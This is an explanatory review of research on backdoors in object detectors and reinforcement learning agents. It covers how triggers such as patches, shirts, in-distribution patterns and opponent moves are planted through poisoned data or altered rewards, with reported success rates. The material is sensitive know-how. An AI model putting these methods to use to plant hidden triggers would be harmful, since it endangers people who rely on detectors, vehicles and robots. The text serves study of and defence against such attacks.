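An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Experimenters check a box's position by dividing the area it shares with the true box by the total area the two cover. This measure is called intersection over union (IoU). Two boxes of 10×10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 5, share 50 pixels and together cover 150, so their IoU is 0.33. A common threshold for a correct detection is 0.5.

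A backdoor in a detector can therefore do more than change a label. Reese and colleagues list four effects: the trigger can delete a box, add a box where there is no object, move a box or relabel it. In their example of deletion, the detector misses a zebra with a trigger patch but finds all the other zebras in the photograph. Other triggers affect every object of a class and can sit in the background. In one TrojAI image, the trigger is in the middle of a roundabout, where it could be mistaken for public art.

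A detector can fail selectively, as with the missing zebra, because it makes many separate decisions about different parts of an image. The poisoned annotations need to be wrong only for the object with the trigger. Every other object keeps its correct box, so the detector learns to treat the one with the trigger differently.

The separate decisions also make an attack's success harder to measure. Dunnett and colleagues found that an older relabelling attack made a detector called FCOS report the target class for 99% of triggered objects in everyday photographs. But FCOS still reported the true class for 76% of them, often by drawing two boxes around one object. Unlike a classifier that gives one label, a detector can return both classes, and the attack's effect then depends on the software that uses them.

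Many earlier studies of vanishing objects measured the drop in mean average precision, a summary of how well a detector finds and labels objects across all classes. Dunnett and colleagues point out that duplicate or misplaced boxes lower this score too, even if no object has vanished. They instead counted, object by object, how often the true class was missing from the output.

### How size, position and colour affect success

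Abad and colleagues ran the broadest test of what makes a patch effective in a classifier. They used four well-known networks and three datasets: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs. They varied the patch's size, position and colour, as well as the share of poisoned images (never more than 2%), and repeated each run five times. They report a total of 11,120 backdoored networks, but this appears to include 1,200 for green triggers on greyscale digits, a combination they did not run.

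Patch size mattered most, more than the share of poisoned images. The patches measured 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width and height, so even the largest covered 0.64% of its area. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, enlarging the patch from 6% to 8% raised the attack success rate on a ResNet from 40% to more than 90%. On digits, the rate for the older AlexNet stayed around 10% with the two smaller patches but reached up to 80% with the largest. A rate of 10% probably means the network has no backdoor, since a clean ten-class network can score that much.

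The effect of position depended on the dataset. On digits and CIFAR-10, small patches worked worse in the middle of the image than in the corners, while in TinyImageNet they usually worked only in the middle. Abad and colleagues suggest that this is because objects are often off-centre in TinyImageNet but centred in the other two datasets. Colour mattered because it affected how much the patch contrasted with the background. In the dark corners of digit images, white patches worked but black ones mostly failed.

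These results seem at odds with the 2017 digit experiments, where a single pixel, 3.6% of the image's width, worked almost every time. This is probably because Gu and colleagues trained the whole network, and on a larger share of poisoned images. Abad and colleagues used transfer learning and kept most layers fixed, so the network had to detect the patch with features it already had. Almost no attacks succeeded when they retrained only AlexNet's last layer, but the network began to learn the backdoor when they retrained all its fully connected layers. Their figures therefore describe networks adapted through transfer learning better than networks trained from scratch.

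Koffas, who also tested text and sound classifiers, likewise found that larger triggers succeeded more often in almost all cases, while the effect of position depended on the network. Position can matter less in networks with global average pooling, a layer that averages each filter's response over the whole image, because the average is much the same wherever the patch is. Koffas found that backdoors in these networks could work even when the trigger was moved to a position not used in training.

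Without such a feature, a backdoor can be specific to one place and size. Liu and colleagues tested this on DETR, a transformer-based object detector. They trained it with a patch 50 pixels wide in the top left corner of 640-pixel images. The patch worked in 87% of cases at its original size. It worked in fewer than 10% when they shrank it to 10 pixels and in about 70% when they enlarged it to 100.

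Liu and colleagues also compared types of trigger across six goals, including relabelling, deleting and adding objects. A patch in its usual corner succeeded 94% of the time on average. Of the triggers spread over the whole image, the Hello Kitty overlay succeeded 65% of the time and a pattern of faint vertical stripes 61%. When they slid the patch across the image, its average success fell to 21%. A detector whose training included varied views of a coffee mug averaged 91% across positions. This supports the idea that the network learns whatever was constant in the poisoned images, so a position that never changed can become part of the trigger. The comparison used pictures of a mug pasted into photographs, so it did not test a real mug in front of a camera.

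### Distance, angle and light

*On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated on video that backdoors can also work on real roads. With a trigger present, detectors labelled real stop and give-way signs as 110 km/h signs, and cars as motorcycles.

Dunnett and colleagues used real signs from the same project to measure how much a backdoor weakens outside edited images. The table shows the percentage of triggered signs that four detectors missed under two attacks: an older one that alters only the training data, and their own, which also requires control of the training process. In the "random position" columns, the trigger's position on the sign varied in both training and testing. The "real signs" columns are for networks trained with the trigger in a fixed position.

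| Detector | Older: fixed position | Older: random position | Older: real signs | New: fixed position | New: random position | New: real signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 62 | 33 | 15 | 94 | 84 | 60 |
| Faster R-CNN | 4 | 0 | 1 | 95 | 89 | 62 |
| DINO | 28 | 8 | 27 | 98 | 92 | 85 |
| YOLOv5 | 65 | 23 | 38 | 93 | 87 | 66 |

Even the stronger attack lost about a third of its success on real signs with three of the four detectors. Relabelling held up better, but the detector often reported the true class as well as the false one. For example, Faster R-CNN with the older relabelling backdoor reported the false class for 94% of real signs and the true class for 99%.

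Ma and colleagues obtained much higher figures with a larger trigger, a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear that cost about $3.50. The backdoor was meant to stop a detector from detecting anyone wearing the shirt. They filmed 19 videos, about 11,800 frames, of people walking, turning and standing in crowds at distances of up to 10 metres. Three detectors that locate and label objects in a single step missed the wearer in 96% to 100% of frames in every outdoor video that showed the front of the shirt. The lowest rate, 83%, came from an indoor video in poor light, where the wearer turned in a full circle only one to two metres from the camera. Within this range, light and angle seem to have mattered more than distance.

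Both the blue cloth and the bear had to be visible to trigger the backdoor. Ma and colleagues included black and yellow shirts with the same bear in the training images and marked their wearers as people, much as the TrojAI team put its patch on other classes. When the wearer of the blue shirt walked away from the camera, hiding the bear, the detector missed them in only 0.75% of frames. Some training images were taken in poor light and at long distances, which probably helped the backdoor work in those conditions. The number of frames overstates how varied the test was, since neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical.

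Faster R-CNN, a two-step detector, resisted this attack when Ma and colleagues could only poison the data. When they also controlled training, it failed to detect the wearer in up to 94% of frames on average. The table shows a similar contrast for road signs, which suggests that the resistance comes from how this detector learns and does not protect against an attacker who controls training.

A trigger can be the way objects interact in space rather than a fine visual detail. *CIS-BA* (2025) used this kind of trigger against two YOLO detectors. The attack's success rate was close to 100% in four videos with varied real-world conditions and only about 5% lower in two with extreme angles and longer distances. A detector may still recognise a spatial relation between large objects when the details of a small sticker have blurred.

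Vision mixture-of-experts models, a newer kind of network, interfere with triggers for a different reason. They cut an image into pieces and send them to specialised subnetworks called experts. To save computation, many of these models discard pieces that seem uninformative, often background. Te Lintelo, Chan and Picek (2025) found in *BadPatches* that this design can split an ordinary trigger between experts or remove it before any expert processes it, so an attacker needs more poisoned data. This protection is incidental, and triggers that fitted inside the pieces the model kept reached an attack success rate of 96.8% without reducing accuracy on clean images.

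## How does a trigger change the actions of a reinforcement learning agent?

A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards instead of labels, so to plant a hidden rule, an attacker has to make the target action seem to earn high rewards whenever the trigger is present. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted such rules in agents that play Atari games. To their knowledge, this was the first backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning agents, and later studies use it as a baseline.

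### Six Atari games

Kiourti and colleagues used the games Breakout, Pong, Q*bert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber. The agent receives the latest frames of the screen and picks one of the game's actions, such as moving a paddle left. The trigger was a grey 3×3-pixel patch in the upper left corner, in a shade that stood out from the background. They inserted it only in the most recent frame, using the same patch formula that applies to still images.

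Backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning agents have been studied with two kinds of attacker. In the strong setting, a customer pays the attacker to train the agent, so the attacker can alter the observations, actions and rewards. In the weak setting, the customer runs the training but uses an environment that the attacker built or tampered with. This attacker can alter the observations and rewards, but not the agent's actions. Neither attacker can change the network's architecture or the learning algorithm.

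In both settings, the attacker occasionally put the patch into a frame during training and replaced the reward that followed with +1 if the agent had taken the target action and −1 otherwise. In the strong setting, the attacker also chose the action, alternating between the target action and a different one. The false rewards stayed within the range of −1 to 1 that Kiourti and colleagues used for all rewards.

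### How the rewards create the rule

The agents learned with an actor-critic algorithm, which trains two networks. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current state onwards if it acts as it usually does. Training compares each action with this estimate:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward expected after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the policy might take. The difference A is called the advantage. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

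Consider a triggered state in the strong setting, and count only the immediate reward. The target action earns +1 and the others earn −1, and the two cases occur equally often, so the average is

V = ½ · (+1) + ½ · (−1) = 0

The target action's advantage is 1 − 0 = +1, and every other action's is −1 − 0 = −1. Each triggered frame therefore pushes the policy towards the target action. The penalty is needed because if every action earned +1 in triggered states, the average would also be 1 and no action would have an advantage.

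In the weak setting, the average depends on the probability p that the agent picks the target action on its own. The average is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the target action's advantage is 1 − (2p − 1) = 2(1 − p). An untrained agent that chooses at random among Breakout's four actions has p = 0.25, so the advantage is 1.5. Once p reaches 0.99, the advantage is only 0.02 and the rule hardly changes any more. Similarly, the slope for the yellow square's weight shrank as the classifier learned its rule.

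This calculation ignores later rewards. Suppose the rest of the game is worth 5 points whatever the agent does now. The target action is then worth 1 + 5 = 6 and the others −1 + 5 = 4, so the average is 5 and the advantage is still +1. If the target action is instead a blunder that reduces the value of the rest of the game to 2, it is worth 1 + 2 = 3, against −1 + 5 = 4 for the alternatives. The average is then 3.5 and the target action's advantage is −0.5, so training makes it less likely despite the bonus. The simple version works well in games where one wrong move in one frame rarely matters.

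### What the triggered agents did

Altering 20,000 of the 80 million states that an agent saw in training, or 0.025%, was enough for the targeted attacks. With the patch on the screen, the backdoored agents chose the target action 99% to 100% of the time. A normal agent almost always spread its choices over several actions.

Kiourti and colleagues measured the damage in Breakout by picking a random moment in a game and counting the frames until the agent lost a life. The table gives the average count with the patch in every frame from that moment on, followed by the average without the patch.

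| Agent | Frames until a life was lost, with patch | Frames until a life was lost, without patch |
|---|---|---|
| Strong targeted attack | 24 | 660 |
| Weak targeted attack | 26 | 621 |
| Untargeted attack | 20 | 741 |
| Normal agent | 723 | 613 |

About 20 frames pass between hits of the ball, so a triggered agent typically missed the next ball it should have returned. Without the patch, the backdoored agents lasted about as long as the normal one. The differences in the last column mean little, because individual results varied by several hundred frames. The normal agent played no worse with the patch, so the patch itself did not disturb play.

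In the untargeted attack, the trigger makes the agent act at random. Whenever the patch appeared in training, the attack replaced the agent's choice with a random action and gave the agent a reward of +1. This damaged play as much as the targeted attacks did, but needed more altered states. In Crazy Climber, for example, Kiourti and colleagues altered 80,000 states, with each available action used in about 8,900 of them.

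This rule is harder to teach, perhaps because the advantage shrinks during training. At first the critic does not predict the bonus, so every random action seems better than average, and training moves the policy towards choosing all actions equally often. As the critic learns to predict the +1 in triggered states, the advantage of every action falls towards zero and this effect weakens. Random behaviour also gives a defender no single target action to look for, and one detection method that found the targeted trigger missed this one.

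### One action or another policy

*TrojDRL*'s targeted attack is an action-level backdoor, in which each trigger produces one action. In a policy-level backdoor, the trigger switches the agent to a different policy, under which it still responds to what it observes. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. An action-level backdoor might make the car turn sharply at a critical moment, while a policy-level backdoor might make it drive to a hospital instead of a school, without fixing the route.

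One pair of conditions covers both kinds. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, write them for an observation x and its triggered version x':

π_backdoored(· | x) ≈ π_clean(· | x)

π_backdoored(· | x') ≈ π_target(· | x')

The notation π(· | x) means the probabilities a policy gives to the available actions after observing x. In an action-level backdoor, π_target always gives one action a probability of 1. In *TrojDRL*'s untargeted attack, π_target gives every action the same probability. In a policy-level backdoor, π_target can be as complex as the clean policy.

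*BACKDOORL* (2021) describes a backdoor in an agent's policy for two-player games, including simulated sumo wrestling and a race in which each player tries to reach a goal. The trigger is a series of moves by the opponent. The victim agent tries to win until the opponent makes these moves, then follows a policy that loses as quickly as possible. The researchers obtained the losing policy by training an agent to minimise the reward normally used to train it to win. The attacker does not have to tamper with the victim's camera or screen, because the victim already observes its opponent's movements.

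Ma and colleagues consider action-level backdoors more dangerous than policy-level ones because they are more flexible. An attacker who can force a left turn could use it repeatedly to steer a car to any destination, whereas an attacker with a policy-level backdoor would have to retrain the agent to choose a new destination. Policy-level attacks also tend to require more control over training and, if the trigger is a sequence, a network with some form of memory. But an attacker using an action-level backdoor has to present the trigger at exactly the right moments, while a single signal may be enough to start a different policy, which in some cases continues after the signal has gone.

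### When altered rewards are enough

*TrojDRL* showed that a fixed bonus of +1 and a fixed penalty of −1 work in six games, but gave no proof that they would work elsewhere. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proved that for any fixed bonus and penalty, there is an environment in which the agent will not learn the target action, however often the trigger appears in training.

A small example from a follow-up study, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, makes the reason clear. An agent at a starting point has two actions. One leads to a state that pays 1 point at every later step. The other, the target action, ends the game with nothing. The first action is worth

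γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ)

which is 99 points if γ = 0.99. Now let the attacker pay c for the target action in the triggered starting state and −c for the alternative. The target action is worth c and the alternative 99 − c, so the target action is better only if c is above 49.5. With γ = 0.999, c would have to exceed 499.5. A reward that is large enough for one environment can be far too small for another.

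Making the reward very large creates a different problem. *SleeperNets* demonstrates it with an example in which an agent can take a short or a long route to a finish. The long route has one more state in which the trigger might appear and earn the agent a bonus of c. If the trigger appears with probability β, this state adds βc to the expected reward. Reaching the finish also earns c, but arriving one step later reduces the value of that reward by (1 − γ)c, where γ is the discount factor. The agent will therefore prefer the long route whenever γ is greater than 1 − β. It learns to take detours for the chance of a bonus, which lowers its performance even when the trigger is absent.

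Rathbun and colleagues also proved that altered rewards can meet both conditions for a backdoor if the attacker can adapt them to the agent's expectations, so that the later consequences of an action in a triggered state no longer affect how the agent values it. The best policy in the altered environment then always takes the target action when the trigger is present and otherwise acts optimally for the original environment. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally, and it applies to the best possible policy, which real training only approximates. In experiments on six tasks, including Atari games, simulated driving and Bitcoin trading, the attack success rate was 100%, and the agents earned at least 96.5% of the normal reward when the trigger was absent.

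This guarantee depends on rewards that can grow without limit. Real environments give rewards within a known range, and many training programs clip anything outside it. Even a simple check for out-of-range rewards would expose such an attack. In the two-action example, natural rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an attacker who stays within that range can give at most 1 for the target action. The alternative is worth γ / (1 − γ), which is more than 1 whenever γ is above ½. γ is usually close to 1, so the attack fails.

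The table shows how much this limit affects attack success. It gives success rates in per cent for *TrojDRL*'s fixed rewards, with and without the limit, and for Q-Incept, an attack from the follow-up study that stays within the limit but also falsifies the training record of the agent's actions.

| Task | *TrojDRL*, rewards of any size | *TrojDRL*, rewards in natural range | Q-Incept, rewards in natural range |
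|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 99.8 | 99.3 | 100 |
| Q*bert | 98.4 | 22.5 | 100 |
| Driving a small robot car | 86.7 | 54.0 | 100 |
| Merging on a motorway | 57.2 | 1.2 | 61.6 |

The first column comes from the *SleeperNets* study and the other two from its successor, so the conditions differ somewhat. But in three of the four tasks, the attack altered a larger share of the training steps in the second column than in the first, so the limit on rewards is the most likely reason for the drop.

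The differences between tasks fit the calculation that includes later rewards. In Breakout, the player can often stand still for several frames without harm, so a small bonus outweighs the reward lost by taking the target action. In the motorway task, merging at the wrong time causes a crash that ends the episode and all further reward. That task also has only positive rewards, so an attacker cannot penalise the agent for ignoring the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that the design of a task could limit the damage from backdoors.

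They also examined whether it helps to force the agent to take the target action during training, as *TrojDRL*'s strong attacker does. In their example it makes no difference, because forcing an action changes how often the agent tries it but not how much reward it leads to. This may be why the strong and weak attacks did almost equally well in Breakout. Forcing the action does matter when the agent would otherwise rarely try it. An untrained agent with four buttons presses the target one a quarter of the time, but a robot that sets several motors to any value in a continuous range will almost never choose a particular combination by chance. Ma and colleagues attribute some failed attacks to this.

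Tests by Ma and colleagues confirm that fixed rewards are unreliable. With rewards of +1 and −1, the attack success rate averaged 57.6% over 13 combinations of task and learning algorithm. It was above 99% for two simulated robots and below 4% in three set-ups with several agents. As expected from the example of the two routes, they also found that larger backdoor rewards made the trigger more reliable but worsened ordinary performance.

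### Reward poisoning without a trigger

Other researchers have studied attackers who alter rewards so that an agent always follows a bad policy. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats the attacker's choice of rewards as a reinforcement learning problem. According to the survey *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this work identified conditions under which such attacks are useless and put an upper bound on their cost where they are feasible.

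*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) provides a test of whether an attacker with limited means could impose a chosen policy in a given environment or whether the environment is intrinsically robust. The test applies to linear Markov decision processes, in which both the rewards and the chances of reaching each next state are linear functions of known features. It involves solving a convex quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve reliably.

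An attacker could probably still use an environment that passes this test to plant a backdoor. To change an agent's normal behaviour, false rewards have to outweigh the genuine ones in states that the agent visits often. A backdoor applies only in states with the trigger, which normal training never produces, so the false rewards in those states have no genuine ones to outweigh.

### Backdoors without altered rewards

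In many robotics projects, the simulator returns only the next state, and the user's own program calculates the reward. An attacker who supplies the simulator then cannot see or change the rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proved that a backdoor is still possible. The attacker controls what happens after each action, so they can make the agent do badly when it ignores the trigger, and the user's own reward function then penalises it. The proof assumes that acting at random is never the best strategy, which is true of almost any task worth training an agent for.

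In four Atari games, the attack success rate was between 97.6% and 99.9%. In three simulated robot tasks with continuous actions, it was between 92% and 99%, with little or no loss of ordinary performance. A version of *TrojDRL* adapted to the same robot tasks reached only 20% to 66%. This seems to contradict Ma and colleagues, who found that fixed rewards succeeded more than 95% of the time with the same three types of robot. The two teams used different simulators and reward formulas, and Ma and colleagues also appear to have altered the recorded actions, which would solve the problem of an agent never trying the target action. Both teams saw ordinary performance fall sharply for some of the robots, including a drop of about half for a simulated one-legged hopping robot.

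Rathbun and colleagues also transferred their agents to real robots with depth cameras, in what they believe is the first demonstration of its kind. A small wheeled robot normally crossed an intersection without hitting another robot, but with the trigger in view it accelerated, hardly turned and crashed. The trigger made a second robot, which was supposed to carry a ball to a table, turn sharply and drop it. The success rates of 92% and 93% for these two tasks come from simulation. The evidence from the real robots is limited to videos and speed recordings from a few runs, so it is unknown how reliably the triggers work on the hardware.

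Poisoned training data can also come from another agent. *Fox in the Henhouse* describes an attack on users who train their agent alongside a policy supplied by someone else. The supplied policy makes only legitimate moves in the environment. Even so, with 3% of the training data affected, the attack success rate peaked above 90% and the victim's total reward fell by 80%. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* that an attacker can also plant a backdoor in an Atari agent after training, by editing its weights without access to its training data.

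## Can one brief signal change everything an agent does afterwards?

The Atari agents in *TrojDRL* pick each action from the last few frames of the game. Once the grey patch is gone from those frames, a backdoored agent receives the same input as if the patch had never appeared, so it goes back to playing normally. A brief signal can change an agent's later behaviour only if something records that it occurred. Many agents have a network with a memory that can keep such a record.

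### Networks that carry a state

An agent needs memory when it cannot observe everything relevant at once. A robot in a maze, for instance, detects only the nearest walls and has to keep track of where it has been. A recurrent network makes this possible by carrying a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the observation at step t, and the agent picks its action from the state hₜ, not from xₜ alone. If two runs are identical except for one observation at step 12, the agent's state, and therefore its action, can differ at every later step.

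In a simple recurrent network, old information fades quickly. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reduces this problem with memory cells. Each cell holds a number c, which changes at every step:

cₜ = f · cₜ₋₁ + i · z

The forget gate f and the input gate i lie between 0 and 1, and z is a candidate new value between −1 and 1. The network calculates all three from the current observation and its own previous output. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and i is 0 at every step without the trigger. When the trigger appears, i and z are both close to 1, so the cell rises to about 1. If f stays at 1, the cell keeps this value for the rest of the run, and the layers that choose the action receive it at every step, as if the trigger were still there. With f at 0.99, the value falls to 0.67 after 40 steps, and with f at 0.95, to 0.13.

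Memory also lets an agent respond to triggers that span several steps. Yu and colleagues distinguish instant triggers, such as a patch in one observation, from sequential triggers, such as a series of actions over four steps. An agent can recognise a sequential trigger only if its network remembers the earlier steps or its input includes them.

### A patch that appears once

Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, planted a backdoor in an agent with LSTM memory. *TrojDRL* appeared the same year, and both teams believed they were the first to plant a backdoor in an agent that makes a series of decisions. The agent starts at the bottom of a grid and has to reach the top right corner without falling into holes, whose positions vary. It sees only the 3×3 block of squares around it. The attacker wants it to go to the top left corner instead.

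In a demonstration, the researchers ran the same agent twice on the same grid. In the first run, it walked to the top right. In the second, a coloured patch appeared in its view at step 12 and disappeared at the next step. The agent then walked to the top left.

To train the agent, Yang and colleagues mixed ordinary runs with runs in which the patch appeared once, at a random step. The rewards favoured the user's destination before the patch appeared and the attacker's afterwards. Since the patch was visible for only one step and the main reward came only at the end, the agent could earn that reward reliably only by keeping a record that the patch had appeared.

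They compared this agent with a clean one of the same design. Success meant reaching the top right corner without the trigger and the top left corner with it. On 17×17 grids with 30 holes, the setting used for training, the two agents' success rates without the trigger were 94.8% and 93.4%. The table gives success rates in per cent for other grids, each measured across 1,000 runs.

| Grid | Holes | Clean agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, trigger |
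|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 7 | 92.8 | 94.6 | 54.9 |
| 11×11 | 22 | 85.6 | 93.9 | 70.1 |
| 15×15 | 15 | 98.6 | 95.9 | 97.6 |
| 19×19 | 19 | 99.5 | 96.2 | 99.4 |
| 23×23 | 23 | 99.4 | 88.5 | 99.3 |
| 27×27 | 27 | 99.8 | 79.5 | 99.6 |

On the smallest grid, the trigger often failed. Yang and colleagues suggest that the memory cells had not yet settled when the patch appeared. On the largest grid, the backdoored agent failed in a fifth of the runs without a trigger. With the trigger, it almost always reached its destination, so it could evidently avoid the holes, and most of these failures were probably accidental activations of the backdoor. A longer walk gives the stored value more chances to change by mistake.

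In one accidental activation, the backdoored agent went to the attacker's corner of an empty 23×23 grid in all 1,000 runs, although no patch ever appeared. Without holes in the grid, every run is the same, so this is one failure repeated. Certain memory cells drifted out of their normal range between steps 23 and 30, and the agent changed course. An ordinary series of observations had acted as a trigger. The researchers also found the opposite case, in which a triggered agent reverted to the user's destination partway through. Most of these failures happened on grids unlike those in training.

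To see how the agent stored the trigger, the researchers ran it 350 times with the patch and 350 times without it. Some cells did not react to the patch, others jumped briefly and returned to normal, and a third group changed and stayed that way for a long time. The clean agent had cells of the first two kinds but none of the third. When the researchers changed the values of some cells in the third group by hand, the agent switched from either destination to the other and still avoided the holes. This is good evidence that these cells stored the agent's goal separately from its ability to navigate, although the researchers give no success rates for the edits.

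Network size matters because one network has to hold two policies and a record of the trigger. Yang and colleagues planted the backdoor in most of the network configurations they tried, but name size as one of the difficulties. Their backdoored agents seemed to use more memory cells than clean ones, so a very small network might not have enough.

The attacker also has to trade reliability against secrecy. A backdoor that responds readily to the patch is more likely to respond to other things too, which a user may notice, but a more selective one will sometimes miss the real trigger. Yang and colleagues add that an agent could register the trigger and act on it only at a later decision, which would make it hard for an investigator to connect the behaviour to the trigger.

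### Triggers that can occur naturally

Outside a simulation, it is hard to make a patch flash up in an agent's observations, because the attacker has to alter the signal between the sensor and the network. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, proposed using patterns in observations that the environment can already produce. A Breakout ball with a particular position, speed and direction is one example, unlike the grey patch in the Atari games, which the games never draw. An attacker might bring about an in-distribution trigger just by acting in the environment.

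Researchers tested the idea in a small grid world where the agent has to cross a "river" of lava through a gap. The trigger was a cross or T shape, sometimes formed by adding a short line of lava to the river. The agent reached its goal in 97 of 100 tests without the trigger and walked into the pattern in 94 of 100 tests with it.

TrojAI's test team later built four environments, which *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. According to Reese and colleagues, the team avoided patches on a screen because they were too similar to the triggers in its image models.

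In LavaWorld, the simplest of the four, the agent crosses a grid from the top left to a goal at the bottom right through the one gap in a line of lava. It observes the 7×7 squares in front of it as numbers that encode what each square contains. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker multiplies all of these numbers by one constant or shifts them by another. In training, the agent earned a positive reward for entering lava when the trigger was present and for reaching the goal when it was absent. A triggered agent therefore walks into the lava. This trigger lies outside Ω, so LavaWorld tests only the basic method, in a setting where failure is drastic and easy to count.

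Randomized LavaWorld tests whether ordinary objects can form a trigger. Ten lava squares lie scattered at random, and the trigger is a cross of five of them, shaped like a plus sign, in the agent's view. The agent should then step into one of those five squares. Such a pattern has to be possible but rare, or the backdoor would keep activating by accident. If ten squares fall at random on an 11×11 grid, the probability that five particular squares are all lava is

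(10 · 9 · 8 · 7 · 6) / (121 · 120 · 119 · 118 · 117) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁶

A cross can be centred in 81 places, so about one layout in 10,000 contains a cross. If the outer ring of squares is wall, the figure is closer to one in 2,000.

The agents that Ashcraft and colleagues selected for analysis always reached the goal when the cross was absent, and they responded correctly in 93% of tests with the cross. Clean agents scored 23% to 25% on the same triggered test, probably because reaching the goal without ever having the cross in view counted as correct.

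In Colorful Memory, a task designed to require memory, the agent starts in a room with a ball or a key, walks down a corridor and has to turn towards the matching object at the far end, where it can no longer see the first one. Each wall square has one of six colours, chosen at random in every run. One version of the trigger is a fixed colour pattern on nine squares around the end of the corridor, one of 6⁹ (about 10 million) possible patterns. When this pattern appears, the agent goes to the wrong object. The pattern is out of view by the time the agent reaches either object, so the agent has to remember the trigger as well as the first object.

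Another version puts the pattern on three wall squares beside the starting point. The agent passes them long before it has to choose, which is the kind of delay Yang and colleagues had described. But three squares have only 216 possible patterns, so this trigger would occur by chance in about one run in 216.

Agents in this environment often chose the wrong object when the walls merely resembled the trigger. Ashcraft and colleagues reduced the problem by also training them on copies of the pattern with a few colours changed, and rewarding the normal choice there. TrojAI's image team had used the same method for its class-conditional triggers. The 24 backdoored agents chosen for analysis used gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM, and succeeded every time, with and without the trigger. Reese and colleagues concede that the task depends only weakly on memory, because the agent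 has to update what it remembers just once.

The last environment, Modified Safety Gymnasium, uses simulated physics instead of a grid. A three-wheeled robot has to drive to a green circle and avoid a red one while teal cubes move around it. It senses the direction and distance of everything nearby with a simulated laser scanner. The trigger is two cubes that keep fixed positions relative to the robot, such as one on each side, and it makes a backdoored robot head for the red circle. This tests whether bystanders could set off a backdoor in a machine that moves continuously. Backdoored robots reached the green circle in 98% of tests without the trigger and the red one in 98% of tests with it. Clean robots drove to the red circle in 3% to 4% of triggered tests.

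This robot has no memory, so the cubes have to stay in formation. If they dispersed, it would presumably turn back towards the green circle. Two randomly moving cubes can easily be on either side of the robot for a moment, but they will almost never follow it that way for a whole run, so it is debatable whether the trigger counts as in-distribution. Ashcraft and colleagues argue that it does because their network receives one moment at a time, but they leave open whether it would for a network with memory.

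The success rates for the first three environments cover only agents that had learned both behaviours well. The next table shows how often training produced agents that reached a 95% success rate in larger sets of runs, which included some other triggers and settings.

| Environment | Clean agents that learned the normal task | Backdoored agents that learned the triggered behaviour |
|---|---|---|
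| LavaWorld | 92.2% | 53.8% |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 100% | 13.4% |
| Colorful Memory | 50.0% | 67.2% |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 100% | 99.6% |

The lava cross was probably hard to learn because it is made of the same squares that the agent learns to avoid everywhere else, so only their arrangement marks it as a trigger, whereas a grey patch has no other meaning. In Colorful Memory, backdoored agents learned more often than clean ones, and Ashcraft and colleagues suspect that the extra training needed for the backdoor helped.

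Ashcraft and Karra expected in-distribution triggers to be harder to detect because many detectors look for anomalies. However, TrojAI's best detectors later did well on agents from the last three environments. The clearer advantage for an attacker is that these triggers require no access to the agent's sensors.

### An opponent's move as the trigger

The backdoor in *BACKDOORL* also depends on memory, and an opponent's moves activate it. The researchers tested it in four two-player games with simulated robots: a race called Run to Goal, with one version for four-legged "ants" and one for two-legged "humans"; You Shall Not Pass, in which one player blocks the other's way; and Sumo. The opponent triggered the backdoor by standing still for a while, which the researchers chose because it looks unremarkable but differs from normal play.

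The researchers first combined a winning and a losing policy in a program with an explicit switch. A user who inspected the program would have found the switch, so they trained an LSTM network to imitate the program's play from recorded games. The recordings did not include the switch's setting, so the network had to infer it from the opponent's movements.

The losing policy had to work quickly because the memory of the trigger fades, so the researchers subtracted a small amount of reward at every step when they trained it. In the human version of Run to Goal, this policy lost after 54 steps on average, while an agent that did nothing took 110 steps to lose. Standing still can be a slow way to lose because a motionless ant, for example, blocks its opponent's path.

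The table gives the backdoored agent's results as percentages of games. The remaining games were ties.

| Game | Wins, no trigger | Wins, trigger | Losses, no trigger | Losses, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9 | 23.8 | 45.0 | 73.8 |
| Run to Goal (humans) | 47.1 | 9.9 | 52.2 | 20.8 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9 | 17.0 | 50.1 | 83.0 |
| Sumo | 28.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 34.4 |

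The trigger reduced the agent's wins in every game, by 17 to 37 percentage points. In the human version of Run to Goal, however, it also reduced losses, and 69% of games ended in a tie. That would satisfy only an attacker whose goal is to stop the victim from winning. Without the trigger, the backdoored agents won about as often as clean ones in three games, but less often in Sumo (28.1% against 35.5%).

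These effects are much weaker than those of a patch in an Atari game. The agent has to recognise the trigger from its opponent's posture and then remember it for dozens of steps. Ants took the longest to lose, about 223 steps, and they also won most often after the trigger, which would fit with their memory of the trigger fading. Longer triggers generally worked better. In You Shall Not Pass, the victim won 27.8% of games after the opponent had stood still for 5 steps, 19.9% after 10 and none after 30. The tables may understate the backdoor's effect, because they compare the victim with clean agents facing normal opponents. A clean agent would probably win more easily against an opponent that wastes time standing still.

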